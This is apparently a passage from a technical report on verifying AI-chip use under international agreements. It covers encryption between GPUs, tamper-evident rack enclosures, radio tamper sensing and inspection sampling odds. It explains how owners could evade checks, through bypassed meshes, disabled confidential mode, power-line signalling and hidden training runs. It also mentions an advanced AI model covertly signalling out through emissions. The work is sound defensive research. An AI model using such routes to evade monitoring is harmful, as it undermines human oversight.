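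Dedicated encryption circuits avoid this competition by leaving the rest of the chip free. AES-GCM suits them well. It encrypts data in separate blocks, so many circuits can work in parallel. The slow part of the calculation doesn't depend on the data, so a circuit can do it in advance and combine the result with the data as they arrive. Petrie and Aarne expect this to add almost no delay, with the authentication tag following separately. Network cards already contain such circuits, but they handle around 100 gigabytes per second, and a Rubin GPU would need 36 times as much.

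Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation, leaves NVLink unencrypted in its secure mode for eight GPUs, a choice that Nvidia attributed to performance. The next generation, Blackwell, has dedicated cryptographic hardware for NVLink, which runs at close to the full speed of the link according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum.

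Measurements show that Nvidia's confidential computing mode modestly reduces bandwidth between GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai ran the same jobs on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with the mode on and off. Turning it on reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18%. All-reduce, in which GPUs add up their results and share the total, slowed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. The paper's table gives this loss as 10%, but these figures imply 16%.

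Small messages slowed down more, with a short write from one GPU to another taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Encryption itself may not account for most of the added delay, because Asad and Grunseid also found that every command sent to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode.

The slowdown for a whole workload depends on how much the GPUs communicate. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1.5% when running a model on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, with well-configured software. Poorly configured software lost 30% to 40%, mainly for reasons unrelated to NVLink. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that throughput fell by 1% to 7.5% in the company's own test on newer B300 GPUs. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower, which Asad and Grunseid attribute entirely to encrypted communication between the GPUs.

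The overhead of encryption also depends on how operators divide the model. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs split each layer and have to combine their results before moving to the next, so the overhead is high. A pipeline, which is how Cerebras spreads a model over several wafers, sends much less data between devices, and Asad and Grunseid report that encryption then adds essentially no overhead.

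Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulation, and 20% with strong support from senior leaders. By that standard, developers would accept encrypted inference under ordinary regulation, but encrypted training would need something like a treaty that both governments were keen to keep. This is awkward because many of the proposed agreements would limit training.

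If the encryption hardware were too slow, the guarantee processors could authenticate a random sample of messages, which Petrie and Aarne mention as a way to get partial protection at a small fraction of the cost. If a guarantee processor checked one message in a hundred, an attacker who altered 500 messages without knowing which would be checked would have about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of escaping detection. Sampling might be good enough for counting operations, which an attacker would have to falsify many times, but it would not keep the weights secret.

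### Switches that add up data in transit

Encryption between endpoints works if whatever lies between them only forwards the data. An ordinary switch has to read the address on a message but not the contents. The switches in an NVL72 rack can also do arithmetic on the data, using a technology Nvidia calls SHARP, which requires them to read the contents.

SHARP mainly speeds up operations such as all-reduce. In training, each GPU calculates its own adjustments to the weights, and the machine must then add these together. Without help from the switches, the GPUs pass partial sums among themselves until each has the total. With SHARP, each GPU sends its numbers to the switch, which adds them and returns the total. According to Nvidia, this can halve the traffic of an all-reduce and make tensor parallelism up to 20% faster. Each switch tray in a Vera Rubin rack can perform 14.4 trillion 8-bit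 operations per second for this purpose.

A switch can't add numbers encrypted with AES without decrypting them first. If one GPU encrypts a 3 and another encrypts a 5, adding the two results produces gibberish rather than an encrypted 8. (Some other forms of encryption do permit addition.) The switch therefore has to hold the keys, decrypt the incoming numbers, add them and encrypt the total, so it would have to become a flexHEG device, with its own guarantee processor and protection from tampering.

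A switch that did arithmetic would be an especially valuable target. Every GPU in an NVL72 rack connects to every switch chip, so under the one-key-per-sender protocol each such switch would need the keys of all 72 GPUs. The switch trays also accept software updates while running, so a verifier would have to know who could issue updates as well as who could open the tray.

Operators could avoid the problem by turning off SHARP, but they would lose its speed. Current encrypted systems already seem to do this. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on the B200 blocks multicast, the feature through which software uses the arithmetic in NVLink switches. Encryption can't be the whole reason, because Nvidia's (2025) operations guide for its secure modes also lists multicast as unsupported in the Hopper mode that leaves NVLink unencrypted.

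Google's pods don't have this difficulty. The TPUs do the adding, and the optical switches only redirect light, so encrypted data would pass through them unchanged.

### Rack-wide encryption in Vera Rubin

Nvidia now offers encryption across a whole rack. Blackwell's confidential mode covers at most eight GPUs, but Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single trusted environment of 72 GPUs and their CPUs. The rack encrypts NVLink, the direct links between CPUs and GPUs, and the PCIe connections to other devices. Attestation covers the processors, network adapters, firmware, drivers and the running workload. Attestation can work without an outside connection, which would matter in a secret data centre. But its reference values come from Nvidia, so a government that distrusted the company would need another way to confirm them.

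Nvidia's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* (Nvidia) promises "near-unencrypted performance" at rack scale. The results on eight Blackwell GPUs make that plausible for running models but more doubtful for training, which showed the largest losses. Nvidia also advertises SHARP, which has the switches do arithmetic, for the same rack, but it is unclear whether they can do so while NVLink encryption is on.

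The larger problem for a verifier is that Nvidia designed confidential computing to protect a customer's model and data from other customers and the cloud provider. Under an AI agreement, the suspect is the machine's owner, who may also run the workload. Asad and Grunseid could turn confidential mode off by changing a setting on each GPU, and a cheating owner could do the same. The GPU could then no longer produce a valid attestation for that mode, but it would still compute. A scheme based on Vera Rubin would therefore need guarantee processors that control the session keys, or at least refuse to issue receipts for unencrypted work.

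Nvidia's threat model is also narrower than a treaty would require. The version Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, for the two generations before Rubin, covers "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device to a PCIe connection to record the traffic, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", which a state with its own data centre could attempt. In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks on commercial secure enclaves, so the processors at each end of an encrypted link still need a shell around them.

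*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, calls for both encryption between accelerators and tamper protection around the cores and memory, where data are unencrypted during computation. According to the draft, a Blackwell GPU depends on a trusted CPU to isolate its memory and check its code. An enclosure around only the GPU would leave out that CPU, which favours sealing a whole compute tray.

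### What each machine would need

A boundary around one Cerebras wafer is enough if hardware inside it encrypts the 300 gigabytes per second that leave. The bandwidth is low and the pipeline tolerates encryption well, so enclosing several wafers together would save little. It is unclear whether Cerebras encrypts these links today. The input-output modules would be a good place to encrypt them, since their programmable chips can run AES. The modules would then have to be inside the enclosure, and the guarantee processor would have to control what gets loaded onto them. When backpacks are chained together, one that only forwards data would not need the key.

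Enclosures around the 18 compute trays of a Vera Rubin NVL72 could be joined using Nvidia's built-in encryption. The switch trays could stay outside if the operator turned SHARP off. With SHARP on, all nine switch trays would also need enclosures and guarantee processors. An enclosure around the whole rack would avoid the overhead of encrypting NVLink and the loss of SHARP, so it makes most sense for training. Traffic to other racks would still need encryption, but the network adapters already have circuits for that.

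Nvidia's previous-generation rack, the GB300 NVL72, is harder to divide into small enclosures than its successor. Its GPUs probably have the same encryption circuits as the B300, for which Nvidia supports encrypted NVLink in groups of up to eight. But B300 systems use Intel or AMD processors, while the GB300 rack uses Nvidia's Grace CPU, which Nvidia lists as not supporting confidential computing. Unless Nvidia can extend encrypted NVLink to the GB300 rack with new firmware, a verifier would have to treat the links between trays as exposed and enclose the whole rack. While they remain in use, these racks may be the main reason verifiers need rack-sized enclosures.

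**TPU pods.** It is unclear whether Google encrypts the links between TPUs. A secure enclave like the one in the TPU 8tx protects data on the chip, but the data may still travel unencrypted to the next chip. Until Google documents that the links are encrypted, a verifier should assume that anyone who taps a cable can read the data.

If the links were encrypted, a rack-sized boundary would work quite well, since only the 96 optical fibres that leave an Ironwood rack would depend on encryption. Encryption would also address the worry that someone might use the optical switches to connect an undeclared rack, because that rack would have no keys and could not exchange data with the declared ones.

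Adding encryption to existing pods would be difficult, because nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. Separate encryption devices could instead go where the fibres leave the rack. Each fibre link carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, which is about what the encryption circuits in a modern network card can handle. But a network card would not support Google's own link protocol, so someone would have to design a device that did, build 96 of them for every rack and show that they did not slow the pod too much. Without such devices or built-in encryption, the boundary would have to enclose the entire pod, including its optical switches, to leave no TPU link exposed.

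## How a rack-sized enclosure could be built

The GB300 NVL72 is the strongest case for enclosing a whole rack, because the links between its trays are probably unencrypted. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure of that size for AI hardware. Manufacturers sell metal shells big enough for a rack, and small security devices have had sensors lining their walls for decades. The hard part is combining the two around a machine that, by Nvidia's figures, draws up to 142 kilowatts and has 90 network adapters.

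### How much wall there is

The company ETS-Lindgren sells a shielded enclosure for a standard equipment rack. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 SRE (Shielded Rack Enclosure)* gives its size as 1.295 metres deep, 0.61 wide and 2.09 high, so its surface area is

2 × (1.295 × 0.61 + 1.295 × 2.09 + 0.61 × 2.09) = 9.5 square metres.

An NVL72 tray is one rack unit (about 4.5 centimetres) high. If it has the footprint of an ordinary server, 45 by 76 centimetres, a close-fitting shell would have an area of 0.79 square metres. The table compares the options for one rack of 72 GPUs.

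| Enclosures | Area of each (m²) | Total area (m²) | GPUs per m² of wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One around the rack | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 18, around the compute trays | 0.79 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| 27, around the compute and switch trays | 0.79 | 21.4 | 3.4 |

One large shell therefore needs a third less wall than 18 small ones, and less than half as much as 27. But an attacker who gets through the large shell at any point reaches all 72 GPUs instead of four. The rack's wall also has twelve times the area of a tray's, and all of it must be intact before a verifier can trust anything inside.

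### Seals

The simplest way to make an enclosure tamper-evident is to put seals across its doors and joints. A plain sticker is a weak seal because an attacker can peel it off and apply a copy. Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* notes that even holographic stickers are not hard to get with the right contacts. A better seal has a random feature that is very hard to reproduce, such as the fibres in paper or the glitter in nail polish painted over a seam. An inspector records the pattern when closing the enclosure and checks that it still matches on the next visit.

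Seals suit large enclosures because the number needed depends on the number of joints, not the area. But they protect only the joints. An attacker could cut a hole in a side panel, tamper with the hardware, and then weld and repaint the panel without touching a seal. Inspectors would need to check the panels too, perhaps by giving them their own random surface pattern. Photographing 9.5 square metres at ten pixels per millimetre would take about twenty 50-megapixel images, which is manageable.

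The surfaces would be harder to reach. Racks usually stand side by side, and the two sides and the floor make up about 65% of the shell. To see them, an inspector would have to disconnect and pull out a machine weighing more than a tonne. Electronic sensors are therefore more useful on a rack than on a tray that somebody can lift onto a bench.

### Conductive meshes and unclonable walls

The usual electronic sensor is a mesh, a thin conductor that runs back and forth across the inside of the wall. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance, which rises sharply if a drill breaks the conductor. The circuit can instead measure capacitance, the amount of charge that neighbouring conductors store at a given voltage. Capacitance changes if somebody removes part of a conductor or alters the material between conductors.

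A careful bypass is harder to detect on a larger mesh, although a clean break is not. Suppose the conductor crosses the wall once every millimetre. It would be about 790 metres long around a tray and 9.5 kilometres around a rack. An attacker could solder a wire across a 10-centimetre length of the conductor and then cut that length out. On the rack, this would change the total resistance by about 10 parts per million. A temperature change of 0.003°C changes copper's resistance by the same amount, so the monitor would not detect the bypass. The designer would have to divide the mesh into many short sections and measure each one separately. For the same sensitivity, a rack would need twelve times as many sections as a tray, along with wiring and connectors to join them across panels and doors.

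A mesh also has to work when the machine is off, or an attacker could unplug the machine first. Most designs therefore use a battery. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (Obermaier and Immler, 2018) reviews these designs and argues that the battery is their main weakness. It adds weight, makes the device less robust, prevents long storage and complicates shipping. It also forces the monitor to use very little power, which makes sensitive measurements harder.

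Obermaier and Immler recommend more work on enclosures with physically unclonable functions (PUFs). The wall of such an enclosure contains many small capacitors whose exact values depend on manufacturing irregularities. When the machine starts, a circuit measures them and converts the results into a secret key. A hole changes some of the values, so the circuit produces the wrong key and the machine can't decrypt its data. The enclosure doesn't need a battery, because the key isn't stored while the power is off.

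The case against batteries is weaker for a rack. A few kilograms of battery would add little to its weight, and the rack is connected to mains power for nearly all its working life. But a PUF wall is harder to build at larger sizes. The circuit has to obtain exactly the same key every time, even though the wall expands as the machine warms up and doors never close in quite the same position. Error correction can compensate for these changes, but too much of it will also hide the effect of a small hole.

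PUFs have other limits at any size. Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so an enclosure may need both. Destroying the key disables a machine only if the key protects something the machine can't run without, such as its firmware. One employee of the manufacturer could leak that firmware and make every opened machine usable again.

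### Radio sensing

Radio could monitor a large enclosure without covering its walls in wiring. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how signals travelled between them. The waves bounce off the walls and everything inside, so a new object changes the signal that arrives. The main measuring instrument recorded the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz, and the researchers compared each reading with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact. If the strength at one frequency was *b* in the reference and is *a* now, the difference is

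d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²).

This is 0 if the two are equal, 0.2 if one is twice the other, and close to 1 if they are very different. The monitor averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

To simulate an attack, a robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. Detection is harder in a running server because fans, temperature changes and the server's own parts disturb the signal. Staat and colleagues ran a server two rack units high for ten days, with its processors switching between idle and full load about every three hours. They first took 300 readings of normal operation and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated the most. The system then detected a 1-millimetre needle at a depth of 40 millimetres at 114 to 116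 of 117 insertion points, without a false alarm. When they replaced the laboratory instrument with radio chips costing less than $5 each, the system detected the needle at 90 to 108 points.

These results are good for such a simple set-up, but less reassuring than they look. Staat and colleagues chose the threshold so that none of the normal readings would exceed it, so the lack of false alarms over those ten days gives little indication of the rate over several years. The 117 points were also only those in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The needle could enter at 170 points, and most of the other 53 were in an area that the server's components hid from the antennas. If the system would have missed the needle at all 53, its detection rate over the whole server was about 68%, though more antennas would improve it.

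A rack would have more hidden areas because radio waves in the enclosure would barely reach inside its dozens of metal trays. The system could therefore protect the gap between the shell and the trays, so that anyone entering would disturb the signal before reaching a tray. But Staat and colleagues found that sensitivity is low within about a quarter of a wavelength of the wall, which is 0.8 to 3.8 centimetres at the frequencies they used. A designer would have to keep cables and other sensitive parts out of that layer.

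Speed may also be a problem. The prototype took a quarter of a second per reading and averaged ten readings, so each result took about 2.5 seconds. The shell around a rack encloses 54 times the volume of the test server. If the shell needed 54 pairs of antennas, measured one after another, a full check would take more than two minutes. Staat and colleagues suggest that several pairs can work at once on separate signals, but nobody appears to have tested this in a rack.

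The attacks were also fairly simple. Staat and colleagues acknowledge that a plastic needle carrying a very fine wire might disturb the signal much less than a metal one. They also assumed that the inside of a computer is too complex for an attacker to predict how a change will affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) questions that assumption, because a determined attacker could build a replica or a simulation and practise on it. This is a realistic concern for AI racks, since the owner may have hundreds of nearly identical ones. The paper proposes a panel inside the enclosure that can change how it reflects radio waves, which makes the signal harder to predict and can improve coverage of hidden areas.

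*Measurement Research Could Help Devices Tell You If They've Been Tampered With* (Horansky, 2026) describes related, ongoing research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on radio-frequency "fingerprints" that could expose altered or substandard devices. For a rack, the main advantage of radio over a conventional mesh, which can't be resealed after it is opened, is that an authorized technician can close the enclosure again and record a new reference.

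### The largest enclosures so far

The best-tested precedents are much smaller than a rack. FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, has four security levels, and devices at Level 3 or above must detect physical attacks and erase their secrets. IBM's 4767 coprocessor, a server card that handles encryption keys, is certified at Level 4 and uses a mesh, voltage sensors and temperature sensors. IBM worked with the materials company Gore on packaging for such coprocessors, according to CircuitNet. According to the abstract of the 2019 CCC talk *Physical Unclonable Functions*, other devices have light detectors, and manufacturers had discontinued some of these enclosures after researchers questioned their security.

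In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although somebody had broken an older IBM model. The Private Machines product, the ENFORCER SRX1, comes closest to an AI server. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* calls it the first "cloud-ready server" with a Level 4 certificate, but CybersecTools' *Private Machines ENFORCER* says it holds several removable computing blades, each built to Level 4. The protected unit therefore seems to be the blade, which makes the SRX1 a precedent for sealing trays more than for sealing a rack.

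Amazon has used a whole server chassis as the boundary for the device that manages its customers' encryption keys, but only at Level 3. Staat and colleagues quote documents describing a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that triggers key erasure. A switch is easy to fit to a larger box, but it detects only the opening of the cover, not a hole drilled elsewhere.

These certificates are also ageing. Both descriptions of the SRX1 refer to FIPS 140-2, which NIST has replaced with FIPS 140-3. NIST scheduled the remaining 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026, so a buyer would now need to check for a newer certificate. Even a current certificate for a small card would be limited evidence about a rack. A standard expansion slot supplies at most 75 watts, about 1/1,900 of a GB300 rack's power, so designers can wrap such a card in a sealed mesh without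 large openings for coolant.

Some larger enclosures rely on strength and locks instead of sensors. The US government approves cabinets for running classified computers, and NAVFAC's *GSA Class 5 IPS Containers* describes one that holds 13 rack units of equipment. It should resist forced entry for 10 person-minutes, covert entry (which leaves traces that an expert could find) for 30 person-minutes, and surreptitious entry (which an expert inspection would not reveal) for 20 person-hours. Such a cabinet would give cameras or guards time to notice an attacker, but it would not be much use in a building where the suspect can work undisturbed for a weekend.

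Nuclear safeguards are a closer match to that situation, because inspectors must leave equipment in buildings that the inspected state controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts its cameras and instruments in tamper-indicating enclosures, whose surfaces and seals show signs of entry. One of its seals, COBRA, is a loop of plastic optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some fibres at random, and inspectors photograph the resulting pattern of light. Petrie and Aarne think that such seals, combined with continuous video, could be fairly simple to adapt to AI hardware. But the agency's enclosures usually contain its own low-power equipment, while an AI rack belongs to the party under inspection and gives off far more heat.

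TamperSec is a start-up developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement for the company, jonathan h wrote that its product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips", and so stops attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. The advertisement mentions sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests some form of mesh, but gives no dimensions or test results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites TamperSec as an example of enclosures for accelerators, but its only source for this is the company's website. The public evidence so far shows what TamperSec intends to build, but not how well the enclosure works or whether it could scale to a rack.

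Chip makers are moving towards smaller boundaries. AMD recently announced programmable chips with a second, sensor-carrying piece of silicon bonded across the back (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). If somebody damages or removes this second piece, the main chip will not start. This design would not protect the links in a rack, but a similar chip could run the sensors in the rack's wall, making it harder for an attacker who got inside to disable the monitor before it responded.

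### Coolant

A rack's wall has to let out as much heat as the power that goes in, which for current racks is about 125 to 142 kilowatts. If water carries away all the heat from a 142-kilowatt rack and warms by 10°C on the way, the required flow is

142,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) = 3.4 kilograms per second,

or about 200 litres per minute. At 125 kilowatts it is about 180. At a speed of 2 metres per second, this flow needs one pipe in and one pipe out, each about 4.5 centimetres across.

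The simplest design lets these pipes cross the wall, but an attacker could then disconnect them outside and push a tool through. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling an opening with a barrier that has no straight path through it. For air cooling, they propose a metal-coated foam whose shape the radio system would also monitor, and they think something similar could work for liquid. At 200 litres per minute, though, foam would resist the flow and collect debris, so sharp bends and a strong grille might be more practical.

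Petrie and Aarne's other option is a closed loop, in which the water that touches the cold plates never leaves the enclosure. A heat exchanger at the wall passes the water's heat through thin metal plates to a separate supply of water outside. Cerebras already cools the wafer in its CS-3 with a closed internal loop, at a much smaller scale.

For 142 kilowatts, the plates would have to be fairly large. Assuming that each square metre passes 4,000 watts per degree of temperature difference, which is typical of plate exchangers, and that the difference is 5°C, the area is

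142,000 ÷ (4,000 × 5) = 7.1 square metres.

The plates can be stacked in a compact block that would fit in or beside a rack. They would also form part of the guarantee boundary, with nearly as much area as the rest of the shell. However, the gaps between the plates are only a few millimetres wide, and an attacker who pierced a plate would still be inside a water pipe. If the inner loop ran at higher pressure than the outer one, a hole would also lower the inner loop's pressure, which a sensor could detect.

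A closed loop makes the chips run about 5°C hotter unless the data centre supplies colder water. It also requires pumps, filters and spare coolant inside the enclosure, where technicians cannot easily reach them. Ordinary pipes therefore look like the better choice for a first tamper-evident rack. A tool pushed up a pipe would still have to cut its way out, and the escaping water could set off the leak detectors that GB300 racks already have. The closed loop makes more sense if the enclosure has to resist a state willing to spend months on a single rack.

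Liquid may not remove all the heat, because some parts of a rack rely on air cooling. If air had to remove a tenth of the heat, about 14 kilowatts, and warmed by 20°C in doing so, the rack would need roughly twelve fans of the size in the government's computer cabinet, with an opening for each. A small radiator inside the shell, cooled by the same water, would avoid those openings.

### Power and data

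The main choice for power is whether to enclose the power shelves, which convert alternating current to low-voltage direct current for the trays. If the shelves are outside the wall, technicians can replace failed supplies without opening the enclosure. But delivering 142 kilowatts at about 50 volts takes 2,800 amperes, so a heavy copper bar would have to pass through the wall. If the shelves are inside, power enters at 415 volts, and ordinary cables could carry the current of about 200 amperes in each of three conductors. But technicians would then have to open the enclosure to replace any of up to 48 supplies.

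Power lines can also carry information out. Filters block fast electrical signals, but they cannot hide slow changes in the rack's power use, so an owner might send messages by varying the workload. This could undermine any network taps a verifier relies on. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains that such taps are effective only if they intercept all or almost all communication. Batteries or capacitors inside the shell could smooth out short variations, though not changes that last for hours.

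Data connections are the easiest to pass through a wall. Optical fibres are thin, and because glass does not conduct electricity, they do not carry stray electrical signals out. The GB300's 72 ConnectX adapters and 18 BlueField processors could use fibres that pass through narrow metal tubes. The management ports are a little harder because they often use copper cables, which need either filters or converters to fibre. These measures deal only with the physical opening, so the data inside the fibres still needs encryption.

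### Shielded racks

The SL5 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, already requires shielded enclosures for racks that process the most sensitive models. The shielding has to reduce emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. It is meant to prevent states from extracting information from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, and to block any attempt by an advanced AI model to communicate with the outside by deliberately varying those signals.

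The figure comes from a US National Security Agency specification, NSA 94-106. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, in *In Compliance Magazine*, lists what is needed to meet it, including shielding on all six sides, special doors, and treatment of every opening and power line. Products on sale show how hard this is at rack size. ETS-Lindgren's 5260 provides up to 100 decibels at 10 gigahertz, but only 10 decibels against magnetic fields at 1 kilohertz. A newer model from ETS-Lindgren (2026), with optional kits for fibre, Ethernet and power connections, provides up to 80 decibels, falling to 60 at 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues list the required level as an open question.

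Power is the bigger obstacle. The 5260's supply provides 3.6 kilowatts (120 volts at 30 amperes), and a GB300 rack needs 39 times as much.

Shielding a rack does not make it tamper-evident, because somebody could open the door, alter a tray and close the door again without weakening the shielding. Small holes might not weaken it much either. Staat and colleagues drilled 636 holes, each 2.5 millimetres wide, in the lid of their server, with negligible effect on shielding at the frequencies they used. The SL5 draft accordingly treats tamper protection as a separate requirement. Shielding does help with detecting tampering by radio, however, because it provides the reflective metal shell that radio sensing needs and keeps outside signals from disturbing the measurements.

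### False alarms

Any sensor that can detect a thin needle can also react to harmless events. In a data centre, these include vibration from pumps, a technician's trolley hitting the door, workers pulling trays out of the next rack, and changes in the rack's own temperature as jobs start and stop. A coolant leak is especially hard to interpret because water strongly affects both radio waves and capacitance, so a leak could look like an attack. An attacker might also start a leak to disguise a real breach.

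Combining sensors would help with some of this. If the leak detectors find water but every section of the mesh is intact, the rack can shut down and wait for an inspection. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype, intended for military devices, that learned to recognize two kinds of normal conditions and four kinds of attack. Its layered response reduced false alarms and allowed the device to recover from them. A rack could pause its work after a weak signal, erase its keys after a stronger one, and take permanent measures only if several sensors detected an attack. However, each extra stage gives a real attacker more time.

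Petrie and Aarne describe three possible ways to permanently disable a chip in response to tampering: capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip, tiny one-way switches built into it that make it unusable, and a reactive material that burns its surface. The capacitors are the easiest to add to existing hardware. A presentation at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) reported results for a destructive response intended for AI accelerators and called it "immediately deployable". The harder task is making sure that a destructive response never goes off by mistake.

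Suppose a data centre has 1,000 sealed racks, each with 72 GPUs and one false alarm every ten years. That is 100 false alarms a year. If each one destroyed all the GPUs in its rack, the owner would lose 7,200 of its 72,000 GPUs every year. Now suppose the owner instead seals each of the 18,000 compute trays separately. The trays have about 1.5 times as much wall in total, so if false alarms are proportional to wall area, there would be about 150 a year. Each would destroy only four GPUs, so the owner would lose about 600 a year. Sealing whole racks would therefore destroy about twelve times as many GPUs. The real ratio could be lower, because some events, such as a severe jolt, would set off every tray in a rack at once.

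Deliberate false alarms are another danger. Staat and colleagues observe that an attacker trying to steal data would gain nothing by jamming their radio system, because jamming would trigger its tamper response. But if the response destroyed 72 GPUs, a saboteur could trigger it on purpose. A rack-sized enclosure that only has to support claims about past use can avoid this risk by recording the alarm and erasing its keys. The work in progress would be lost and somebody would have to inspect the rack, but the GPUs would survive. A rack that has to enforce limits on future use needs a stronger response, which is a good reason to put any destructive mechanism in smaller enclosures inside the rack.

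## What one breach is worth at each size

In a sealed rack of 72 GPUs, a false alarm puts all of them at risk, and a successful break-in gives an attacker access to all of them. Petrie and Aarne consider this a drawback of large enclosures, but how much it matters depends on how many accelerators the attacker needs. They suggest that stealing sensitive data might require only one device, while evading limits on use might require thousands or millions.

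### Stealing a model

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and a data centre that serves a popular model holds many. At four bits per parameter, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model discussed earlier fits in the four GPUs of one GB300 compute tray, so 100,000 GPUs could hold up to 25,000 copies. Breaching a whole rack rather than one tray might expose 18 copies instead of one, but the thief gains nothing from the other 17.

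Very small enclosures help a little, because each may hold less than a whole model. A GB300 GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would have to breach three single-GPU enclosures, or about 20 Cerebras backpacks, to collect these weights.

On the other hand, more enclosures mean more chances that one of them is faulty. Suppose that one tray enclosure in 10,000 has a flaw that a thief could exploit. Among 25,000 trays, the chance of at least one flaw is 92%. A rack has about twelve times the wall area of a tray, so suppose it is twelve times as likely to be flawed. Among the 1,389 racks needed for 100,000 GPUs, the chance is then 81%. The flaw rate is invented, but the two results will be similar whatever the rate, because total wall area differs by a factor of only 1.5. For theft, the size of the enclosure matters much less than whether it erases its keys in time.

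### Misusing many accelerators in secret

Suppose that the owner of 100,000 GPUs has promised to use them only for declared work, but wants 1,440 of them for a hidden training run. That many GPUs could support a significant run. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that about 20,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in two years. A Blackwell GPU is worth a little over two H100s, so 1,440 of them could perform roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ in the same time.

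If the enclosures are racks, the owner has to open 20 out of 1,389. If each GPU has its own enclosure, the owner has to open 1,440 out of 100,000. The opened fraction, *p*, is 1.44% in both cases. An inspector who picks *n* enclosures at random, and always recognizes an opened one, finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9856¹⁰⁰ = 77%

for 100 inspections. (The formula allows the inspector to pick the same enclosure twice. Without repeats, the figure for racks rises to 78%.)

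The 100 rack inspections cover 7,200 GPUs, or 7.2% of the fleet, while 100 single-GPU inspections cover 0.1%. The extra coverage doesn't improve the odds of finding an opened GPU, because each rack contains either 72 of them or none. After checking one GPU in a rack, the inspector learns nothing new from the other 71.

Nuclear inspectors reason in much the same way. In *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Geist (2017) divides the amount of material that could make a bomb by the average amount in each item. The result, rounded up, is the number of items a cheating state would have to empty. In Geist's example, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies with 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235 each, and the amount of concern is 75 kilograms. The state would have to empty 15 assemblies, and inspectors need to check five for a 50% chance of catching it. A 77% chance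 of detection is respectable by the standards of the IAEA, which aims for 90% with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50% with less sensitive material, and 20% when checking seals on that less sensitive material.

Rounding up to whole sealed units matters when the owner needs only a few GPUs. If inspectors have sealed each rack, an owner who wants four GPUs still has to open a whole rack. The table shows the chance that 100 random inspections find a breach.

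| GPUs the owner needs | Rack enclosures | Tray enclosures | Single-GPU enclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 72 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 4 | 7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

For small violations, large enclosures give the inspector better, though still poor, odds per visit. Such violations are realistic. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third report in the flexHEG series, that a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or deploying a model. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that dangerous capabilities may need less computation over time, which would move hidden training runs down the table.

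Using fewer GPUs for longer may not help the owner much. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) considered a developer who does this while inspectors repeatedly sample chips for traces of forbidden training. A longer run gives the inspectors more rounds of sampling, so the chance of detection fell by less than 5% even for runs 100 times as long. The same applies to broken seals, as long as the damage stays visible. If the owner opened two racks instead of 20 and used them for ten times as long, ten rounds of 100 inspections would have a 76% chance of finding an opened rack.

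Inspectors need to choose their visits more carefully when a fleet has enclosures of different sizes, which could easily happen because GB300 machines may need rack enclosures while Vera Rubin machines can use tray enclosures. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* assumes that a cheating operator takes everything from as few items as possible, and an owner of GPUs would likewise prefer to open racks, since each holds more GPUs than a tray. Suppose half of the 100,000 GPUs are in 694 sealed racks and the other half are in 12,500 sealed trays. If inspectors give every enclosure the same chance of selection, most of their 100 visits go to trays, and their chance of finding at least one of 20 opened racks is only 14%. They can raise it to 77% by picking GPUs at random and inspecting the enclosure each one is in.

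### When an inspection misses

So far every inspection of an opened enclosure has succeeded. Parshall, whose subject is hidden data centres rather than seals, calls the real chance of success *d* and gives a formula for the number of inspections needed:

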